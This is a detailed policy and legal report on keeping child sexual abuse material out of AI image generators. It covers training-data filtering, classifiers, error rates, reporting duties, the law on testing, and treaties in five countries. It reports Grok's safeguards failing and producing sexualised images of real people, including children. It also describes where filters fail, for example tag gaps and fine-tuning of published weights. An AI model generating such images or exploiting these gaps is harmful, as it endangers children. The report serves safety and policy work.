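NCMEC counted more than 12,000 other reports of CSAM in AI training data that year. That figure is hard to reconcile with an NCMEC official's remark in the Bloomberg investigation that companies other than Amazon had made only "a handful of reports". Google and OpenAI said they had found and reported suspected CSAM in their training data. Meta said it searched for CSAM but would not say whether it had found any. Anthropic said it had searched and reported none.

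These are the companies' own accounts. Thiel could study LAION-5B because it was open, and suspected that closed datasets had the same problem to varying degrees. No outside researcher appears to have published a comparable audit of a large commercial developer's private image data. A company that barely searches its data can truthfully say it found very little, and can avoid the bad publicity that Amazon got for searching carefully and reporting everything.

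Developers also train models on images that other models have made. In a proposed class action filed in August 2026, an abuse survivor accused xAI of reusing abusive images from its own chatbot as training data (Berg, 2026, *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*). The allegation has not been proven, but if a developer did reuse outputs this way, lists of known images would offer little protection, because each output would be a new file.

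### What each filter can catch

In hash matching, an analyst at a hotline or clearinghouse views an illegal image to confirm what it shows, then adds its fingerprint, or hash, to a shared list. The developer's software computes a fingerprint for every image in the training data and removes the matches. Exact fingerprints identify only identical files, while perceptual fingerprints, the kind PhotoDNA uses, also identify resized or slightly changed copies. The developer chooses how close a match must be, and a looser setting catches more altered copies but also more innocent pictures.

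Fingerprint matching cannot find an image that no analyst has seen, and the lists of known images rarely include drawings. INTERPOL's list excludes artificially created images. The IWF fingerprints that LAION used covered the British categories A to C, which grade indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs but not "prohibited images", the legal category that covers drawings. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, mentions an NCMEC list for AI-generated CSAM, which should help find fakes that somebody has already reported. But an international list of illegal drawings would be difficult to compile, because the same drawing could be illegal in Britain and legal in Japan.

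A classifier can flag images that no one has identified before. Its developer trains it on labelled examples to estimate how likely a new image is to show abuse. The software then removes images above a chosen score or sends them to a reviewer. Most of the examples have been photographs, because police and hotlines collect those in large numbers. A classifier that has learned from real skin, lighting and body proportions may not recognise the same content in a line drawing.

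Newer classifiers may be closing this gap. OpenAI released one in November 2026, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that SafetyKit, which tested it, found that it detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. This is a strong result, but it has to be weighed against how many lawful drawings the classifier would also flag, especially those of anime characters of uncertain age. Even a correct detection doesn't establish that a drawing is obscene in England or offensive in Australia.

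For illustrations, developers therefore still depend heavily on text. Art websites often attach captions, tags and content ratings to pictures, and a developer can exclude any picture whose tags suggest a minor in a sexual context, or exclude an entire website. Both methods require few resources and can be applied before anyone downloads or looks at the picture.

Keyword and tag filters are weak because they depend on what the uploader wrote. LAION's original filter used keywords, but Thiel noted that some were legal terms that people sharing abuse images would not use. Tags can be missing, wrong or in another language, and a drawing whose tag gives the character's age as 20 may pass the filter even though Australian law would treat it as showing a child. Keyword filters also remove harmless pictures. For example, a filter that looks for "brat" anywhere in a caption will discard photographs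 of a "celebration".

### One illustration collection under five laws

Suppose a company wants to train a model on several million anime illustrations from the web, a small number of which show sexualised characters who look under 18. Japan's child pornography law does not apply to invented characters, so the company can generally keep the collection there. Elsewhere, the risk depends on what the company does with the collection.

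Copying the pictures from the web can count as accessing illegal material in Canada and Australia, and as receiving it in the United States if it is obscene. The English offence for drawings covers only possession. But if an artist made a drawing from a photograph of a real child, English law may treat it as a photograph, and downloading it can count as making it. The tags are unlikely to show which drawings were made from photographs.

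Storing the pictures is possession. Neither Canada's personal-use exception nor the American right to keep obscene material at home would protect a company that has other people's drawings on its servers. In England, a panel from a serious graphic novel could lose the context that made it lawful when a developer stores it among millions of unrelated images.

*Labelling* changes what the company knows. Before anyone has looked, it can say that it had not seen the illegal drawings and had no reason to suspect they were there. This is a defence in England, and in other countries it would make the necessary state of mind harder to prove. Once an employee has tagged a drawing as a sexualised child, the company can no longer make that argument and has to delete the file quickly or show a lawful reason for keeping it. This could discourage companies from checking their data, although a company that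 refuses to look after being warned about a source may have trouble claiming ignorance.

Transferring the collection can be the most serious step. Canada punishes importing or distributing such material more heavily than possessing it. In the United States, moving obscene images between states can be an offence even where keeping them at home is not. A Japanese company that emailed a sample to colleagues in Toronto and Sydney could expose those colleagues to charges over files that were legal in Tokyo. Selling the collection might also be a crime in Japan under its general obscenity law if the pictures were obscene.

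The safest approach is to filter the tags and source addresses first, then download only what remains. A company can also keep the collection in one country and send only the trained model abroad. This reduces the risks of transferring the collection, but foreign law may still apply to the model or the pictures it produces.

### Who may inspect the images or train a detector

The Stanford researchers could compute and compare image fingerprints, but they left viewing the images to the Canadian centre. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* advises developers to use detection tools such as PhotoDNA or work with child-protection organisations instead of investigating suspected images themselves.

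A company that does look for illegal images in its training data has only limited legal protection. In England and Canada it would have to justify the work afterwards, while in Australia it would need a minister's approval for research beforehand. Japan's possession offence probably does not apply to a company trying to remove the material. None of these rules gives an ordinary developer clear general permission to collect abuse photographs and train a classifier on them.

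In practice, developers rely on organisations that already handle such material. NCMEC helped OpenAI train and evaluate its classifier, which OpenAI offers free to groups it approves. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that to be approved for free tools of this kind, a group must be able to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. A small research team that only wants to clean a dataset may be unable to do either.

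Developers have also largely had to trust that these tools work well. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) write that platforms relied on fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers to find new CSAM. They welcome OpenAI's decision to publish its test results and call it rare in the field.

The countries that ban the most drawings may be the hardest places to build a tool for finding them. A company in Japan could probably collect and label a large set of sexualised anime of invented characters to train a detector, but the same project in Canada or Australia would carry a serious risk of prosecution.

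### Why removing illegal images is not enough

A perfect filter for illegal images would still leave ordinary photographs of children and legal pornography in the training data. A model can combine features it has learned separately, as Kale, Portnoff and colleagues showed in an experiment with blonde hair and eyeglasses. According to 404 Media, the LAION-5B study said that the presence of abuse images did not necessarily change a model's output drastically, because the model could already combine the concepts of children and sexual activity. It added that the images probably still had some influence, and that repeated copies could reinforce the likeness of particular victims.

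To prevent the combination, a developer has to remove at least one of its parts. Removing only photographs may not be enough. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) includes paintings, sculptures and digital art in its definition of a child image, because a model can learn a child's shape from an artwork and then render it realistically. A developer that wants to prevent realistic CSAM therefore has a reason to filter its illustrations even if they are all legal.

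Removing sexual images is also difficult, because "sexually explicit conduct" is hard to define precisely enough for software. Creţu and colleagues cite research showing that a well-known family of models could still produce explicit images after its developer had filtered out training images with high explicitness scores. An earlier team removed every image of a person and could not get the resulting model to draw people. This seems to have worked, but few customers would want such a generator.

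### An experiment in removing children

Creţu and colleagues chose to remove images of children. They first tested more than 20 automatic methods for finding these images on hand-labelled samples from two public datasets. The table shows the methods that found the most children using captions, images or both.

| Method | Children found, general dataset | False alarms | Children found, face dataset | False alarms |
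|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions only | 59% | 6% | 68% | 7% |
| Images only | 88% | 11% | 86% | 7% |
| Both | 94% | 35% | 92% | 13% |

The false-alarm rate is the share of images without a child that the method flagged. Combining text and images found more children but also flagged many lawful pictures of adults. The caption results suggest that filtering illustrations by text alone would be unreliable, since even a capable language model reading the captions missed about a third or more of the children.

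The researchers then trained image models from scratch on the full datasets and on filtered versions. Their filter removed about 27% of each dataset, but they estimate that it left at least 9,800 images of children in the general dataset and nearly 519,000 in the face dataset. Because they could not legally or ethically test for CSAM, they tested whether the models could produce a child wearing glasses, and asked people to judge the results.

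Filtering made this only slightly harder. The researchers needed at most 12 requests to have a 95% chance of getting at least one such picture. The children's average apparent age also rose from between seven and eight to about 15. That may make a model less useful to some offenders, but it does little to improve a company's legal position, because a character who looks 15 is still under the age limit of 18 in England, Canada and Australia.

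For models with published weights, the protection almost disappeared. After further training on pictures of children, the filtered models needed at most one more request than the unfiltered ones. Filtering also made no significant difference when the researchers adapted a model to reproduce one particular child, which they tested with child actors and harmless pictures.

Better detection could help a developer leave a concept out of a model completely, but it cannot stop someone else from adding the concept to a published copy. The researchers simulated a perfect filter by using a Pokémon character that first appeared after an existing model's training had ended. The model could not draw the character from a description. After further training on pictures of it, 87 of 100 test images showed the character wearing glasses.

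Filtering also affected ordinary uses. Models trained on the filtered face dataset were worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most of the playground photographs had children in them. Requests for a mother produced older women, and in models trained on the filtered face dataset, requests for a woman or a mother more often produced paintings or other stylised images. A filter with fewer false alarms avoided some of these effects but caused others. The standard measure of overall image quality mostly did not change, so a developer that checked only that measure could miss these effects.

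Detection is also slow and expensive. Processing a dataset of two billion images one at a time would take between 10 and 476 years, depending on the method. A large company could shorten this by running many computers at once, but the researchers estimated that the most accurate method for the face dataset would cost $23,400 for only 34 million images.

The experiment probably understates what filtering can contribute to a commercial service. The researchers tested filtering alone, but a company that keeps its model on its own servers can also block requests, inspect outputs and suspend accounts. On the other hand, the models were small, and the researchers expect a larger dataset to make misuse easier because the same filter would miss more pictures of children. It is also uncertain how well glasses stand in for sexual content. An auditing method announced in July 2026 might provide more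 direct evidence because it tests a model for harmful abilities without generating images, according to WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*.

### What companies promised and what they have shown

In April 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced that it and other large developers had committed to Thorn's safety principles. The companies promised to source training data responsibly, remove CSAM from it and report confirmed cases. They also agreed to publish annual progress updates.

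Creţu and colleagues note that Thorn goes further, advising developers to keep images of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content. OpenAI did not include this separation in the commitments it listed in its announcement. A company could therefore keep its promise to remove illegal images and still train one model on both images of children and adult pornography.

There is reasonable evidence that large companies now scan for known CSAM. Amazon could not have made its reports without scanning, and OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) says that the company removes such material from training data and reports confirmed cases. But the practice seems to have spread slowly. In January 2026, almost two years after the pledge, a Thorn data scientist told Bloomberg there had been "a big shift in the last year" in companies asking for help cleaning datasets.

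Evidence of separation is much weaker. In their statements about scanning, no company says how many images of children remained in a training set, whether the same set included pornography, or how it treated illustrations. An outsider could check the first two points in an open dataset such as Re-LAION-5B. For a closed dataset, the developer would have to publish the figures or let an independent auditor examine the data.

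## Checking outputs: the Grok case

A company that runs a model on its own servers can check every picture before the customer sees it. This check is useful because a model can still combine children with sexual content even after its developer has filtered the training data. In December 2025 and January 2026, the safeguards on xAI's chatbot Grok failed to block a very large number of sexualised images of real people, including children.

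### What happened on X

In late December, xAI launched a feature that alters images and videos. Users realised they could ask Grok's account on the social network X to undress people in photographs without their consent (Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). The account posted the results publicly, so whenever the safeguards failed, the image was published at once.

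There are two main estimates of how many sexualised images Grok produced. The New York Times (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them, or 41%, sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, studied the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, when Grok made about 4.6 million images. It used AI to help sort a sample of 20,000 and classed 12,995, or 65%, as sexualised. Applying that share to all the images gives a total of 3,002,712, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that about 23,000 of these appeared to show children, or one every 41 seconds.

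The figure for children is much less certain than the total. It amounts to 0.5% of all the images, or about 100 pictures in the sample. If the sample was random, the 95% margin of error is less than one percentage point for sexualised images as a whole, but the 95% range for the number showing children runs from about 18,500 to 27,500. Sorting mistakes could widen that range. Software that wrongly flagged one picture in 400 would produce 50 false flags in a sample of this size, so the accuracy of the figure depends heavily on how carefully people checked the flagged images.

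AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), a separate study of more than 20,000 images, found that 2% showed someone Google's Gemini model judged to look 18 or younger. This is four times the CCDH share, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the 2% can include non-sexual pictures and counts people who look exactly 18, who would legally be adults.

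Neither study counted illegal images. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes all 23,000 images as child sexual abuse material, which goes further than the evidence. Many of the requests were for bikinis or underwear. An English jury could find such a picture of a child indecent, while a Canadian court might decide that it showed neither explicit sexual activity nor a sexual organ. The scandal mainly involved altered photographs, so the estimates are of little use to a company that wants to know how often its generator draws sexualised anime characters who look under 18.

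### How the company and regulators responded

On 2 January, X acknowledged lapses in its safeguards after Grok made sexualised images of two minors. X restricted the feature on 14 January, but Engadget reported that the separate Grok app could still undress real people in images. In February, Reuters found that Grok would make sexualised images even when the user said the person had not consented, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's SpaceX just got sued over 3 million Grok AI images*. Virginia's attorney general alleges that nearly 30% of the images of children in the CCDH study were still public at least a week after researchers identified them.

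X described stronger checks in a statement on 23 November. Classifiers now examine each request before Grok generates an image and each image afterwards, according to Pulso SLP's *X refuerza medidas contra deepfakes sexuales de menores en Grok* (2026). X blamed people who deliberately broke its rules. That may be partly fair, but any public image generator will attract such people, so a company has to design its safeguards with them in mind. X gave no error rates for the new classifiers.

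The British regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) lists the duties at issue, including assessing risks before making major changes to the service, preventing people in the UK from seeing child sexual abuse material, and removing illegal content quickly. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

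In October, Ofcom said it had gathered extensive evidence and would decide whether X had complied. It had not issued provisional findings. It also said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images inside the standalone Grok service because of gaps in how the Online Safety Act covers chatbots. The company restricted that service anyway after Ofcom contacted it. It blocked images of real people in revealing clothing, and later stopped users with British internet addresses from generating or viewing pornography. The second restriction should also stop many sexual drawings, although Ofcom's stated aim was to keep pornography away from children.

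American states have relied partly on consumer protection law, which lets them argue that a company's promises were false without proving that each picture was a crime. In January, a group of attorneys general asked xAI how it would stop Grok from making these images, remove existing ones and act against the users responsible (D.C. Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*). Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November. The defendants include SpaceX, which bought xAI in February (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued by Two US States Over Grok AI*). The states allege that the companies misled consumers about safety and cut the team testing Grok's safeguards to two or three people. No court has ruled on these claims.

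Canada's Privacy Commissioner extended an existing investigation of X in January to cover the deepfakes, and Australia's eSafety Commissioner looked into Grok. The Japanese government began its review of sexual deepfakes the same month.

### What an output check must decide

A check that followed the law of all five countries would have to answer four questions about each picture.

| Question | Why the answer matters |
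|---|---|
| Is the image sexual? | A suggestive pose can be enough in Australia but usually not in Canada |
| Does the person look under 18? | Apparent age is central in every country except Japan |
| Does it pass for a photograph? | The answer determines the offence in England, and can determine whether American prosecutors must prove obscenity |
| Is a real child identifiable? | Japan's child pornography law requires a real child, and American law treats identifiable children differently |

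If a system answered each of the four questions correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all four right for only about 81% of pictures. A company can avoid some of this difficulty by blocking every sexual image of a person who looks under 18, because it then needs only the first two answers. It needs the other two mainly to apply different rules in different countries or to decide what to report.

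A classifier often cannot tell from the finished picture whether it was based on a real child. An invented face may resemble a real child by coincidence, and a cartoon made from a school photograph may look nothing like the pupil. The company's own records are better evidence because they show whether the user uploaded a photograph or named somebody in the request. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* advises developers to link every upload to a user. Such records would also be useful to a prosecutor in England, where a cartoon derived from a photograph can count as a photograph.

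OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes how the company combines several checks. A language model first reads the request and can refuse it. A second model, trained to reason about both images and text, then examines everything the user has supplied, including uploaded pictures. The second model also inspects the finished image. Only this last check can catch a harmful result from an innocent request, and it can block the image before the user sees it.

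Smaller developers need to check that the moderation tools they rely on cover images. OpenAI's general moderation service has a category for sexual content involving minors, but according to the company's guidance, that category works only on text, so it would not flag such content in pictures.

### Why apparent age is hard to judge in anime

Judging age from a photograph is already difficult, even for a doctor, as the Tokyo case about computer graphics showed. But a real person at least has a date of birth, so a researcher can test a classifier on photographs of people whose ages are known and measure how often it gets their ages wrong.

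An invented character has no date of birth to check, so researchers have to ask people how old the character looks and treat their answers as correct. Age is harder to judge in anime because artists commonly give adults large eyes, small noses and smooth skin, which people associate with children in photographs. Height and body shape can help, but a close-up may not show them, and some artists draw adults with childlike proportions. A classifier trained mostly on photographs could therefore classify adult anime characters as children. If its developer corrected this by training it on more adults drawn this way, it might then miss drawings of children.

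The people who label the examples may also disagree. Suppose six out of ten reviewers think a character looks 16 and the other four think she looks 20. A classifier trained on the majority view can at best predict what most of those reviewers thought, and a jury might side with the minority. If the label also recorded the disagreement, the company could treat a character whose age is disputed differently from one who plainly looks eight.

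Information outside the drawing can help, with limits:

- **Stated age.** A caption that gives an age under 18 is a good reason to block a sexual picture. A stated adult age is much weaker evidence, because the user can write it whatever the drawing looks like.
- **Setting.** A classroom makes it more likely that a character is meant to be a pupil, but teachers and university students are also found in classrooms. Clothing is similarly ambiguous, because adults wear school uniforms as costumes.
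- **The request.** The user's words may reveal an intention that the picture leaves unclear. They may also be misleading, since the model can draw a much younger character than the user asked for.

A cautious system would therefore count these clues towards refusing an image, but would never allow a drawing that plainly looks like a child because the character's stated age is adult. It would still refuse some lawful pictures of adult characters, particularly those by artists who favour youthful faces.

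### What the published error rates measure

Most companies publish little about how often their checks fail, and the percentages they do publish can measure different things. A detection rate is the share of harmful images that a classifier finds. Precision is the share of flagged images that are harmful, and it depends on how common harmful images are as well as on the classifier.

Newsroom America reports that fal, a company that hosts image generators, had people review the high-confidence flags from OpenAI's November 2026 classifier and confirmed 72% as previously unknown CSAM. That figure is the classifier's precision on those flags only, whereas the 90% that SafetyKit found for drawings and animations is a detection rate. Neither figure can be converted into the other, so they do not show that the classifier works better on drawings than on photographs.

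OpenAI also compared the classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. It estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images while finding about the same number of abusive ones. An image it flagged would therefore be about twice as likely to show abuse. That would be a substantial improvement for reviewers, but the proportion of correct flags under either tool cannot be calculated from these figures.

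The training-data experiment by Creţu and colleagues gives both a detection rate and a false-alarm rate for photographs and other ordinary web images, but its methods were for detecting children, not sexual content. No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to give both rates for sexual drawings of apparent minors.

Tests of a whole system are also difficult to interpret. OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.5 with requests designed to make it produce images that broke its rules. Among the sexual requests, 0.52% led to a forbidden image that the checks would not have blocked, compared with 2.07% for the previous version. These percentages would fit a test of 193 requests, which would mean one failure for the new model and four for the old one. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between them. It gave no separate results for minors or for drawings, so the test provides very little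 evidence about either.

Using an automated grader can also hide some failures. In its tests of the previous version, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* counted an image as a violation if that was the consensus of ten judgments by a grading model. It then calculated the share of those images that the request check and the image check each caught. This is a sensible way to test whether the image check adds anything to the request check. But if the grader mistakes an anime child for an adult, the image is left out of the calculation, and the reported detection rate is too high.

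### Why most flags can be wrong

The following figures are hypothetical. A generator produces one million sexual drawings, and 1% of them show characters who look under 18. A classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

Of the 10,000 drawings of apparent minors, the classifier correctly flags 9,500 and misses 500. It also wrongly flags 49,500 of the other 990,000, or 5%. Only about 16% of its 59,000 flags are correct. The classifier is 95% accurate on both groups, but the second group is 99 times larger.

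The result changes a great deal with the share of drawings that show apparent minors:

| Share showing apparent minors | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95,000 | 45,000 | 68% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 49,950 | 2% |

A company might reasonably accept these error rates for blocking, because the harm to any one customer is small. It would refuse one lawful drawing in 20, and a customer whose request was refused could ask for another picture. Artists who draw youthful-looking adults would have a stronger complaint, because the mistakes would mainly affect them.

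Reporting flags to the police is much more serious, because an innocent customer could lose an account, face questioning or have devices seized. If the company reported every flag, about five out of six reports would concern drawings that showed no apparent minor, and investigators would have less time for reports about real children. Even the 9,500 correct flags would not all be evidence of a crime, because a sexual drawing of an apparent minor is not automatically illegal in every country.

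A stricter setting would reduce wrong flags but would usually miss more drawings of apparent minors. To catch as many of these as before and have nine out of ten flags be right, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 0.1% of the other drawings, instead of 5%. People can also review the flags. At 30 seconds each, 59,000 drawings would take about 490 hours. Reviewers would quickly dismiss the obvious mistakes but, like the classifier, would have trouble with characters of uncertain age.

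Some companies already separate these responses. Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* says that the company, which makes image and video generators, manually reviews all flagged content before reporting confirmed cases. Runway made 516 reports in 2025. ChatGPT now removes a flagged conversation, shows a warning and pauses the user's access for 24 hours, according to Newsroom America. Repeated violations can lead to a closed account or a report to the authorities. A pause is unpleasant for someone who did nothing wrong, but it is far easier to reverse than a criminal accusation.

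### What companies must report, and to whom

The five countries have different reporting rules, and a drawing can be illegal without a company having to report it.

| Country | Main recipient | Do drawn depictions count? |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | National Crime Agency | Apparently, if they are prohibited images |
| Canada | Police, with public web addresses going to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection | Yes, if they meet the Criminal Code definition |
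| Australia | Australian Federal Police | Yes, if they meet the Criminal Code definition |
| United States | NCMEC | Apparently not as part of the mandatory duty |
| Japan | No general duty to report | No, if the child is invented |

In Britain, the Online Safety Act imposes the reporting duty on the platforms it regulates. Its list of child sexual exploitation offences appears to include possession of a prohibited image, so a platform may have to report a drawing as well as a photograph. But the chatbot gap that limited Ofcom's investigation could also limit this duty, because the Act more clearly covers a website where users share generated pictures than a standalone generator that sends each picture only to the person who asked for it.

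Canadian internet services must notify the police if they have reasonable grounds to believe that someone is using the service for one of these offences. Australian internet service providers and hosts must refer material to the federal police once they know their service gives access to it. Both duties rely on definitions that include drawings, but to be sure a drawing qualifies, a company in Australia would have to judge whether reasonable people would find it offensive. Japan only asks internet companies to try to cooperate with investigators.

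Section 2258A of title 18 of the United States Code requires a provider to report to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible after it gains actual knowledge of an apparent violation. The provider does not have to monitor its users or search for illegal images, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A*. A provider with at least 100 million monthly users faces a fine of up to $850,000 the first time it knowingly fails to report, and up to $1 million after that. Smaller providers face lower maximums.

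The reporting duty no longer seems to cover drawings. An earlier reporting law, OpenJurist's *42 USC 13032*, named section 1466A, which covers obscene cartoons. Congress amended the duty in 2018, and the list of offences in the current text, in Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers*, appears to omit that section. The current duty does cover child pornography, which federal law defines to include images "indistinguishable" from a real minor. A company may therefore have to report a photorealistic synthetic image even though a court might later find that its owner had a right to keep it at home. Companies can still report obscene anime images voluntarily.

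Some image generators may not be "providers" under the statute. The earlier law applied to companies offering electronic communication or remote computing services to the public. A hosted generator arguably fits, because it processes and stores customers' files on remote computers. Large developers report to NCMEC in any case.

A report needs enough information for someone to act on it. Oregon alleges that xAI sent NCMEC more than 135,000 reports and that fewer than 13,500 were initially usable, because the rest lacked basic details such as location. If that is correct, accurate classifiers alone would not have solved the problem. OpenAI's guidance recommends including internet addresses and device identifiers, which help NCMEC send a report to the right country. A good report would also distinguish an uploaded photograph from a generated picture and include any source image, because a child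 in the source may need help even if the output is clearly synthetic.

### Why testing a generator can be a crime

The most direct way to test a safeguard is to ask the model for the forbidden image, but if the safeguard fails, the tester may have committed a crime. English law is particularly strict because its defence of legitimate reason does not cover making an indecent pseudo-photograph, even one the tester deletes immediately.

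The Crime and Policing Act 2026 deals with this by letting ministers authorise testing. Authorised developers and child-protection bodies can then look for failures without relying on prosecutors to be lenient. The Act does not protect an employee or outside researcher who acts without authorisation. British ministers also cannot protect a tester from another country's law, which matters if a team in London uses servers in Virginia or sends results to colleagues in Sydney.

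The United States appears to have no federal equivalent, so researchers there have to use harmless stand-ins, as Kale, Portnoff and colleagues did. Section 2258A helps a company handle images it finds, but does not permit it to make new ones. A report to NCMEC counts as a request to preserve the material for one year, and the provider must keep it secure. Police may not return images of apparent child pornography to the provider, so a company cannot expect to get reported files back to improve its classifier.

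American law leaves somewhat more room for testing with drawings, because a sexual drawing of an invented minor is generally illegal only if it is obscene. But a tester cannot know in advance whether the model's output will be obscene. A company in Canada or Australia would have to rely on the defences for scientific work or approved research. Japan's child pornography law would not prevent tests that produce only invented characters.

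Outside researchers could measure Grok's failures because its account posted the images publicly. Nobody outside the company can count what users requested in private chats, as Pulso SLP notes. Even with public posts, a researcher who opens suspected images to check them takes a legal risk in some countries. These limits make it hard to verify X's claims about its new classifiers without official permission or access to the company's records.

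Companies can test less directly by checking whether the model refuses a request before it generates anything, measuring whether it can combine harmless features, or asking an organisation that lawfully holds abuse images to run the classifier on them. The last method can measure how well a classifier recognises known photographs. It is less useful for anime, because these organisations hold far fewer drawings, and it cannot measure how often the generator would produce such images.

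## Setting one minimum rule for every country

A universal floor is a minimum rule that an image-generation company applies in every country, even where local law allows more. The company can still add stricter rules where local law requires them. Governments, police forces and payment companies have already written minimum rules, which differ in what they prohibit.

### What the treaties require

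Three treaties deal with sexual images of children who do not exist. All three let a government opt out of part of the duty.

| Treaty | What it covers | What a country may opt out of |
|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention on Cybercrime (2001) | Real minors, people who appear to be minors, and "realistic images" of minors | People who appear to be minors, realistic images, and the offences of procuring and possessing |
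| Lanzarote Convention (2007) | Real children, simulated representations and realistic images | Making and possessing images of a "non-existent child" |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime (2024) | Material that "depicts, describes or represents any person under 18" | Anything that does not represent "an existing person" |

The Lanzarote opt-out is the narrowest, because a country that uses it must still punish people who share the images. In 2024 the committee that oversees the treaty suggested that governments consider giving up even this opt-out (Council of Europe, 2024).

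The UN treaty's opt-out is much wider. Article 14, in the text published by the Council of the EU, lets a country limit every offence, including distribution, to material about real people. Digital Watch reported that Japan defended the clause during the negotiations by arguing that material that does not depict real children does not directly infringe their rights. C-Fam, a conservative American advocacy group, objects in *The New UN Cybercrime Treaty Opens the Door to Child Pornography* that the clause allows countries to decriminalise material that has been illegal until now.

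That objection goes too far, because the treaty repeals no national law and Article 14 also preserves any international obligation that protects children better. A country that has to punish the distribution of realistic images under the Lanzarote Convention would still have to do so. But the clause shows that governments could not agree on a worldwide ban on images of invented children, even in a treaty that takes effect only after 40 of them ratify it.

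The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child takes a stricter view. Its 2019 guidelines interpret the 2000 protocol on the sale of children, which Japan and the United States have both ratified. The committee encourages countries to ban sexual representations of non-existing children, "in particular" when offenders use them as part of exploiting real children. Its recommendation is therefore stronger for material used in grooming than for a privately owned comic.

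*Regulating Lolicon* argues that the treaties Japan has ratified already oblige it to ban such drawings, and offers Australian and Canadian law as models. The guidelines do not fit this argument very well, because they are not binding and the committee would have had little reason to "encourage" a ban that the protocol already required.

### Which of the five countries opted out

Three of the five countries limited what they accepted under the Budapest Convention. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Cybercrime* reproduces the statements of four of the five, and WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, reproduces Japan's.

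| Country | Reservation on images of minors |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom (2011) | Opts out of the clauses on people who appear to be minors and on realistic images |
| United States (2006) | Applies both clauses only as far as its Constitution and federal law allow |
| Japan (2012) | Opts out of both clauses and of the offences of procuring and possessing, except for crimes under Article 7 of its 1999 Act |
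| Canada (2015) | None |
| Australia (2012) | None on content, only on jurisdiction over ships, aircraft and citizens abroad |

A country's reservation is a poor guide to its law. The United Kingdom and Japan have similar reservations, but English law punishes anyone who makes a photorealistic image of an invented child and Japanese child pornography law does not. The British government explained its reservation by saying that Scotland had no offence covering a realistic image that was not derived from a photograph of a real person. That is hard to reconcile with Scotland's offence on pseudo-photographs, which depends on how an image looks, but it would be correct for a realistic painting.

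Governments mostly wrote these statements to match laws they already had. *Senate Executive Report 109-6* recommended the U.S. statements so that the country could carry out the treaty consistently with existing law. Japan accepted the treaty two years before it banned possession. The part of its reservation about possession has therefore lost most of its purpose, but the part about realistic images still describes Japanese law.

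Of the five, only the United Kingdom has joined the Lanzarote Convention. Greijer and Doek found that three parties had used the convention's opt-out. Even if the United Kingdom is one of them, its pseudo-photograph offences already go further than the opt-out would require.

The Council of Europe's joint statement of June 2026 asked governments to review their opt-outs. It also suggested that police prioritize material showing real children, and that governments hold companies accountable when their tools can produce illegal images and lack adequate safeguards. INHOPE welcomed the statement in *Council of EU Committees Affirm* (2026). The statement refers to "simulated or realistic representations" and does not mention drawings. International law therefore supports a company's rule on realistic images much more strongly than one on cartoons.

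### The European Union's two new rules

The EU is revising its 2011 directive on child sexual abuse, which sets minimum criminal laws for member states. The Council of the EU's *The draft Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which sets out the governments' negotiating position, kept the phrase "realistic images" and supported adding "reproductions and representations" to keep the definition up to date with technology. The Council justified this partly by asserting that viewing such material, whether real or only realistic, is often the first step towards physical abuse. The research on synthetic images does not support such a confident claim.

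On 22 June 2026, negotiators reached a provisional agreement on a revised directive, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU confronts abuse with AI-focused law updates, extended justice timelines* reports that the directive would make it a crime to design or adapt an AI system to produce CSAM, to distribute such a system, or to own or distribute instructions for making the material, including prompts. Parliament and the Council still had to approve the deal, and member states would then have three years to change their laws.

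The children's rights coalition ECLAG (2026) called the agreement a strong minimum standard but was still waiting for the final text. Technical work on that text was due to continue for months, and its wording will determine how the directive treats drawings. Member states can adopt stricter rules than the directive requires.

A separate EU rule applies to companies. The AI Act has banned AI systems that generate or manipulate CSAM since 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*.

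The version of the ban that negotiators agreed in May covers tools built for abuse and also any system that a company puts on the EU market without reasonable safety measures to prevent such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). Paul, Weiss advises in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* that the ban reaches providers of general-purpose systems. Britain's new offence depends on whether a tool was made or adapted for producing illegal images, so a careless developer with no such purpose is more likely to break the European rule than the British one.

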